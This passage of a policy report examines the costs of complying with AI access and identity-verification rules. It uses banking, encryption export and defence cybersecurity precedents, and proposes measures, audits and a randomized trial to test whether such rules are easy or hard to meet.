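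The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for cloud companies has the same weakness, because the department was very unsure how many companies its rule would affect. If past rules are a guide, its cost estimate for a single company is more reliable than its total for the industry.

A larger review found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* covers 47 federal rules, 40 of them with usable cost comparisons. The cost forecast was too high for 16 of the 40, too low for 12 and accurate for 12. Agencies' benefit forecasts leaned more towards overestimates, with 19 too high and two too low.

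OMB classified the cost of the coke oven rule as underestimated, noting that the required engineering controls were not feasible. The rule can therefore count as cheaper than forecast if judged by what companies spent, or more expensive if judged by what full compliance would have cost.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten earlier surveys, all of which found more forecasts too high than too low, and argued that this does not prove bias. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the agency forecasts the average, $100 million. The forecast is unbiased, but it will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the ratio of forecast to actual cost averages 1.33. Counting the forecasts that were too high has a similar problem, because a few very expensive rules can pull the average above what most rules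 cost.

Simpson found only 18 pairs of forecasts and results precise enough for a statistical test. The test did not detect bias, but with so few pairs it could easily have missed it. The errors were large, with forecasts ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times it. Good records seem to make forecasts more accurate. For eight Dutch environmental rules, the combined forecast of about €12 billion was only 13% too high, which the researchers attributed to the country's relatively good statistics.

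Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised 34 comparisons across 24 rules and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. But under one US biofuel rule, the credits that fuel companies needed cost up to 1,400% more than EPA had forecast, partly because advanced biofuels and the equipment to deliver them developed more slowly than the agency had assumed.

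*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Cost estimates were most often wrong because they used the wrong baseline or didn't allow for new technology. The working paper version, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), found that companies complied with nearly 70% of the rules in a substantially different way from the one EPA expected. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it complied with a rule about foreigners' access by cutting off all users. An estimate based on the price of passport checks would not have included the cost of cutting off everyone.

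These findings don't justify lowering every cost forecast for an AI rule, because the reviews mostly compare direct spending, such as equipment and operating costs. Harrington and colleagues say agencies generally leave out the costs of disrupted production, diverted management attention and discouraged investment, and only sometimes include waiting time. These may be the largest costs for a frontier developer.

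Many companies also had time to find cheaper methods. While the US government spent two years preparing its rule on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, industry was working on substitutes. Harrington and colleagues suspect that when industry protests delay a rule, the delay often lowers its cost. They also found that agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules based on economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies choose the cheapest way to comply. An order to deny particular people access to a model gives companies much less choice in how to comply.

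### Customer identification in banks

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required US regulators to set minimum standards for identifying bank customers. The regulators published the final rule on May 9, 2003, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, told banks to comply by October 1. Banks had less than five months to adapt to the final rule, though they had known since 2001 that one was coming.

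A bank has to collect each customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, then verify their identity within a reasonable time. Many banks could rely on a driving licence or passport, according to a summary that the U.S. Department of State (2003) distributed, but the rule also allowed other methods.

Most banks had little to change. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, wrote in 2003 that all banks already took extensive measures to verify customers as good business practice. Banks would therefore have borne much of the cost of these checks even without a rule.

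In July 2003 the Treasury considered tightening the rule by requiring banks to keep photocopies of identity documents or by restricting the use of foreign ones. It received more than 34,000 comments and recommended no changes, according to ALTA's *Treasury Announces Results of PATRIOT ACT Section 326 Notice of Inquiry* (2003). Later rules added work, and since 2018 banks have also had to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer. In June 2025 regulators simplified the process slightly by letting banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party.

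The best cost figures come from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). It estimates what 11 banks spent in 2018 complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Their direct costs ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Verifying customers was the most expensive part, at 29% of the total on average. The sample was too small to represent all banks, and GAO did not measure the 2003 identification rule separately, so its figures can't be used to check forecasts for that rule.

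The smallest banks paid the most relative to their size. The costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and about 0.6% at the three largest, according to GAO.

Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that, in the same study, due diligence cost an average of $15 per new account, with a range of $5 to $44. At $15 each, checking a million people would cost $15 million, less than half the $39 million implied by the Commerce Department's 2024 assumptions. An AI developer might pay even less by using an automated passport check, but probably not if a government expected it to investigate customers as thoroughly as a bank does.

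The $15 leaves out the customers that banks turned away. In a survey for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of the 86 banks that served money transmitters, companies that send money for other people, had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Some of these customers had not supplied information the banks needed, and compliance costs had made others unprofitable. GAO also estimated that 80% of banks near the southwest border had closed accounts over money-laundering risks. Some of the customers may have been criminals, but nonprofits that send money to high-risk countries also reported closures to GAO.

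### Encryption software

Encryption software raised a problem closer to that of AI models, because millions of people could download it. In the mid-1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock data, were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days.

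Under US export rules on encryption, companies had to check how strong their product's encryption was and where the buyer was. Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for export. Many Americans used the weaker version too, because they had to fill in a form showing they were eligible for the stronger one.

Estimates of the cost varied widely. In 1996 a National Research Council committee put lost sales at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Part of the difference is that the institute counted effects across the whole economy. Nobody can check its forecast against results because the government removed most of the restrictions less than two years later.

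The government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in December 1996. In January 2000 the department began letting companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost any country after one technical review of each product. A company could usually ship 30 days after applying. In 2010 the department dropped the wait for most mass-market products and let companies classify these products themselves and report once a year. It reduced the reporting again in 2021.

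Companies had spent three years under the Commerce Department's rules without finding a good way to sort buyers by nationality. The problem was solved by a rule that depended mainly on the product instead of the buyer. The equivalent for AI would be to review each model once and then let the developer sell it widely. That would spare developers most identity checks, but only if officials were willing to let foreigners have the model's abilities. Officials accepted foreign access to encryption in 2000, but they might not accept it for a model that can break into computer networks.

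### Cybersecurity certification for defence contractors

Defence contractors have had much longer to adapt. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required companies that handle its sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, but at first it mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. In 2020 it introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) with five levels, which it reduced to three in 2021. It began adding CMMC requirements to contracts on November 10, 2025, and is phasing them in over three years.

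Contractors have to check their own systems, including who can log in and how staff store files, and check whether their subcontractors are certified. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000 over three years. It expected about 77,000 companies to need one, for a total of roughly $8 billion to $9 billion every three years.

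The Pentagon's estimate covers the cost of proving compliance. It leaves out the cost of the security measures themselves because contractors were already supposed to have them. Many did not, which is partly why the Pentagon created the certificate, and those companies will pay more than the estimate suggests. It is too early to compare the estimate with what the whole industry spends.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity, as CMMC's levels try to do. Of the options they consider for AI, they expect binding government standards for all high-risk developers to give the best security at the highest cost, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

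### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The number of checks and the time allowed for them differ greatly.

| Who has to comply | What they check | How many checks | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in GAO's study | Each new customer | Under 200 to several hundred thousand new accounts a year per bank | Almost five months after the 2003 rule |
| Encryption exporters after 2000 | Each product | One review per product | Usually a 30-day wait |
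| Defence contractors | Their own systems and subcontractors | About 77,000 companies every three years | Three-year phase-in |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Each user's nationality | Up to hundreds of millions of people | A few hours |

A 30-day review was tolerable for a program that would sell for a year or more, but a frontier model such as GPT-5.6 could lose its lead over competitors in that time.

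Banks also earn more from a typical customer than AI developers do, and have long known who their customers are. A $15 check is a small expense for an account that may stay open for ten years. The same check would take three-quarters of the first month's revenue from a $20 subscription, and a developer might never recover the expense from someone who uses a free chat app under a made-up name.

An AI developer that hosts its model can close an account as soon as it learns that the user is ineligible, whereas an encryption company could not recall a program after somebody had downloaded it. The AI developer can therefore start with cheap checks and correct mistakes later, if the law allows for mistakes.

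Resale of model access through software is harder to compare with banking. The nearest equivalent is the money transmitter, because the bank knows the company but not everyone whose money it sends. Many banks responded by closing transmitters' accounts, and a developer might drop small resellers for the same reason. The developer would record one lost customer for each API key it cancelled, even if thousands of people had been using the model through that key.

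## What evidence would show that access rules are easy or hard to meet?

The claim that an access rule is easy to meet can be tested only if it specifies the rule, the developer, the deadline and an acceptable number of mistakes. One such claim would be that a developer with 10 million consumer accounts can apply a nationality rule within 30 days, admit fewer than 1% of barred users, refuse fewer than 1% of eligible ones, and spend less than $2 a year per active account. The claim would be false if the developer exceeded any one of these limits. Developers hold most of the data needed to check such a claim, but none of the main frontier AI laws requires them to publish that data.

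*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) includes a sample law that sets error limits for a compliance test. The law would fine anyone who exports, without authorisation, the weights of a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect only after the Commerce Secretary had found an automated test that identifies such models with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, for at most $10,000 a model. At those error rates, a test would make only a few mistakes across a few hundred models, but a check that wrongly refused 1% of 100 million eligible users would turn away a million people. A claim about users should therefore give the number of mistakes as well as the percentage.

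### Seven measures

The cut-offs below are illustrative. Both sides would need to agree on them before anyone saw the data.

| Measure | Who holds the data | Favours "easy" | Favours "hard" | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from order to accurate compliance | The developer | Under 30 days | Over 180 days | A total shutdown takes hours and looks fast |
| Barred users admitted | Nobody directly; test users can give an estimate | Under 1% | Over 5% | The average hides how often determined users get in |
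| Eligible users refused | The developer and its verification contractor | Under 1% | Over 5% | People who give up before the check don't count as refused |
| Yearly cost per active account | The developer and its contractor | Under $2 | Over $20 | It omits work that customers and resellers do |
| Eligible customers lost | The developer's billing records | Under 1% more than in a comparison group | Over 5% more | A rival's launch can cause the same loss |
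| Releases delayed | The developer's launch plans | None by more than a week | Several by a month or more | The developer may have needed the time anyway |
| Requests for extensions | The agency | Few, for short periods | Many, even from well-staffed companies | Asking costs little, and companies that are ready also gain from more time |

The rate of admitting barred users and the rate of refusing eligible ones are useful only together. A developer can bring the first to zero by refusing everybody, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and the second to zero by admitting everybody.

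Extensions are probably the weakest measure, because an agency often grants them to everyone at once. According to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Companies that were ready got the same extra time as companies that had not started, so the postponement doesn't show how many were struggling to comply. Regulators may also need the time, for example to finish the technical standards companies are supposed to follow.

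### Full compliance on paper

A lack of recorded violations doesn't show that access rules are easy to meet if the regulator hasn't inspected anyone. Similarly, if every business customer ticks a box confirming that its staff are eligible, the developer can report that it has certified 100% of its customers without having excluded anyone.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence available to an outside reviewer into four kinds:

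- structural, such as published policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports
- operational, such as interviews with staff about what they actually do
- technical, such as monitoring systems and code

The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues suggest uses only structural evidence. Applied to an access rule, it would show that the developer had a policy of excluding barred users, but it could not detect that the policy failed. They warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security.

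An auditor could get better evidence by recruiting people who are barred, with the regulator's permission, and asking them to try to open accounts. If a check admits 2% of barred users, it has a 36% chance of refusing all of 50 testers, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the check works. With 300 testers, the chance is about 0.2%. If the check refuses all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that it admits fewer than about 1% of people like them. Some testers should know how to disguise a location or borrow an account, or the result will apply only to people who make little effort to get around the check.

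Low spending is ambiguous too, as it was under the 1976 coke oven rule, because it can mean either that a rule is easy to meet or that companies are only partly complying. Announcing inspections is one way to tell which. If spending then jumps although the rule and the number of users stay the same, the earlier spending paid for only partial compliance.

### Why a developer might withdraw

A withdrawal like the one in June 2026 may reflect a short deadline or fear of a penalty rather than an impossible rule. Suppose a product earns $1 million a day from eligible users, and each day of service carries a 3% chance of a $50 million fine for admitting a barred user. The expected fine is $1.5 million a day, so the developer is better off withdrawing, even if its check is 99% accurate.

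A government could find out why a developer withdrew a model by changing one condition at a time. If the developer restored access after getting a longer deadline, the deadline was probably the obstacle. If it restored access only after officials promised not to fine honest mistakes, the obstacle was probably the penalty. If neither change brought the model back, the rule itself was probably too difficult or too expensive to meet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed the rule and then dropped it, so nobody learned whether more time or a promise of leniency would have brought Fable 5 back.

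### Comparing companies and regions

Economists often compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, because companies of almost the same size should otherwise have similar costs. This method would be hard to apply to the $500 million revenue threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It usually needs hundreds of companies, but few developers of any size train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and in most years there may be only one or two near the threshold.

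Fast growth makes it harder to compare developers just above and just below the revenue threshold. New York's law counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer that earned $550 million last year and one that earned $450 million are similar in size on January 1, but if the larger one then grows tenfold and the other doesn't grow, most of the difference in their spending will be unrelated to the law. Developers can also avoid the computing threshold, and Ansari describes several ways to do so, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or using more computing power each time the model answers.

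A threshold study would be more practical if a future access rule exempted small resellers or business customers, since there are thousands of those.

Comparing regions requires fewer companies. Suppose that after a new rule, monthly cancellations rise from 4% to 9% in the country it covers, and from 4% to 6% in a similar country without the rule. Cancellations would probably have risen by 2 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is 3 points. This estimate is too high if users in the first country disguise their location and sign up again in the second, because the researcher then counts each of them as a loss in one country and a gain in the other. Researchers can reduce this error by classifying customers by the country where their payment card was issued.

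A count of compliance hours doesn't include what consumers lose when a rule drives products off the market. As a precedent from privacy law, O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave. The benefit to consumers also fell by about a third, so people had valued at least some of the missing apps.

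### Matched cost records

For direct spending, the best evidence would come from two or more developers that kept the same records under the same rule. Each would log staff hours by task, contractor fees, computing and appeals for the same 12 months, and an auditor would check a sample of entries against payroll and invoices. For each entry, the developer would also record whether it would continue the work if the rule ended. This would help estimate what developers would spend without the rule, though they have reasons to bias their answers.

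O'Keefe and Frazier also cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, which could serve as a benchmark. A developer with a $1 billion payroll would match that average by spending $13.4 million on all regulation. Audited records showing $50 million spent on access rules alone would strongly support the view that the rules are burdensome. Spending of $1 million would support the opposite view, provided that the controls kept test users out.

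Without such records, people keep citing old estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites the 17% and €400,000 figures from the 2021 dispute over the draft AI Act. Asking AI models for new estimates doesn't solve the problem. The three chatbots that Rinehart consulted gave estimates ranging from 90 to 580 hours for the first year of a California rule on privacy risk assessments.

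### A timed trial on 12,000 accounts

A trial of identity verification could measure several of the seven indicators at once. A research organisation would recruit 12,000 paying subscribers to a chat app and confirm independently that all of them were eligible under a mock nationality rule. It would not pass this information to the developer. It would then assign 4,000 people at random to each of three groups:

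- The developer doesn't check the first group.
- The second group has 30 days to complete an identity check.
- The third group has 48 hours.

Anyone who misses the deadline loses access until they pass. The main outcome is the share of each group still paying after 90 days.

Suppose 90% of the unchecked group would still be paying, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 88%. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

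(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² = about 3,830

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of two points. Groups of 4,000 are slightly larger than the calculation requires.

The deadline would be the main problem if only the 48-hour group lost many subscribers, and the check itself would be the cause if both checked groups lost about the same number. The developer would also record how many people had verified after six hours, a day and a week, to show how much of an order like the one in June a company could carry out immediately. Because every participant is eligible, every refusal is a mistake. If the check refused 3% of those who attempted it, the researchers would know the true rate to within about 0.6 of a percentage point. To measure wrongful admissions, they would need a separate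 group of barred testers.

The main source of bias is that people who volunteer for a study of identity checks probably mind showing a passport less than the average subscriber does. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but the trial would still underestimate how many people would leave under a compulsory rule. A developer that already planned to introduce a check could avoid most of this bias by randomly choosing which accounts to ask first and comparing them with those not yet asked.

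A trial of business accounts would have to be much larger, because employees of the same company tend to pass or fail together. If each company supplied 120 employees and differences between companies accounted for 5% of the variation in results, each group would need about seven times as many people, or roughly 27,000 employees from 220 companies. The design doesn't work for people who use a model through a reseller, because the developer cannot observe them.

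### What reporting and audit laws will reveal

The new state laws produce evidence about the dangers of AI but almost none about the cost of complying. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties under the California law: to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to disclose the hours or money it spends on compliance. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy.

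The law's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), says that models from smaller companies may also need legislation one day. If California lawmakers considered such legislation, they would want to know what the existing duties cost.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer's report on a new model must state any general restrictions on its use. Over several years, these reports would show when developers introduced access controls and how strict the controls were, but not how many people were turned away. The state's own annual report, due from 2028, will cover incidents and safety.

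New York might be able to collect cost data without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office" that runs the scheme. The office could try adding questions about staff hours and refused users. Developers might object that the section is about identifying companies, their owners and their contacts.

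Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. They begin in 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and explain every deviation from the law. Those explanations may be the most informative part of the audit, because a developer might admit that it skipped a step for lack of staff or time. But the auditor doesn't have to assess what the developer spent on compliance. The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also lets developers redact trade secrets from the published report.

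The audits will also add costs. Homewood and colleagues list managers' time, staff interviews, lawyers to supervise access to documents, and fees that rise with the reviewer's hours.

New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the Illinois Senate text contains a similar charge. Each developer will therefore know exactly how much this part of compliance costs, though it will probably be among the smallest costs.

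The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari notes that this threshold, like the others he reviews, does not account for what happens when people use the finished model, which is when a developer has to decide who gets access. The Act's technical documentation includes the acceptable-use policy, methods of distribution and energy consumption, among other topics, but has no heading for compliance costs.

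It would be much easier to judge how hard access rules are to meet if these annual filings also reported accounts checked, accounts refused, successful appeals, staff hours and contractor fees. A state could protect business secrets by publishing only totals across developers, but if a total covered just two developers, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own.

### Will automation make today's figures obsolete?

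In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) argues that AI will cut the cost of complying with regulation to nearly zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of that cost to remain, but they think AI agents will be able to follow changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, file reports, train staff and write to regulators. Current agents can do much of this. Under access rules, they could also trace a customer's owners through several company registers, read an identity card in an unfamiliar script, or sort appeals.

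Some costs would remain. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that forbids a developer to distribute a model's weights for six months, and software cannot shorten that wait. Lost customers are a larger cost. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the checks and staff review made up 6% of the total cost, so making them 90% cheaper would save about 5% of the total, or $1.6 million. Cutting wrongful refusals from 3% to 1% could be worth almost as much, about $1.4 million, because it would keep another 14,400 eligible customers.

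Research on automated compliance has mostly concerned documents. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) is a dataset for measuring how well language models judge whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. In *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), Driouich, Cao and colleagues built a system in which one agent looks for missing controls and another ranks possible repairs. They tested it on nine AI systems, with promising results, but still expect people to stay involved. The Computing Research Association's *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) also favours partial automation in which the written law, not a software version of it, remains authoritative.

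Picking out ineligible users is a different problem because the people who supply the information may be lying. Marino and Lane, who believe manual compliance cannot keep up with modern AI systems, describe verifying information from untrusted sources as an open problem. A stranger's passport photograph is one example, and AI helps forgers make convincing ones.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators use "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until software can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. For example, an access rule might take effect once an approved identity check met set limits on errors and cost. Officials would then have to measure the cost before enforcing the rule, which they seldom do now. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous model may arrive before the software does. Officials who thought Fable 5 was already a threat would not have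 accepted such a delay.

Researchers can keep their figures useful for longer by recording hours, prices and the number of checks separately, each with a date, so that others can update the ones that have changed. An estimate of staff hours from 2026 may be wrong within a year, but the share of people who would give up access rather than show a passport will probably change more slowly.
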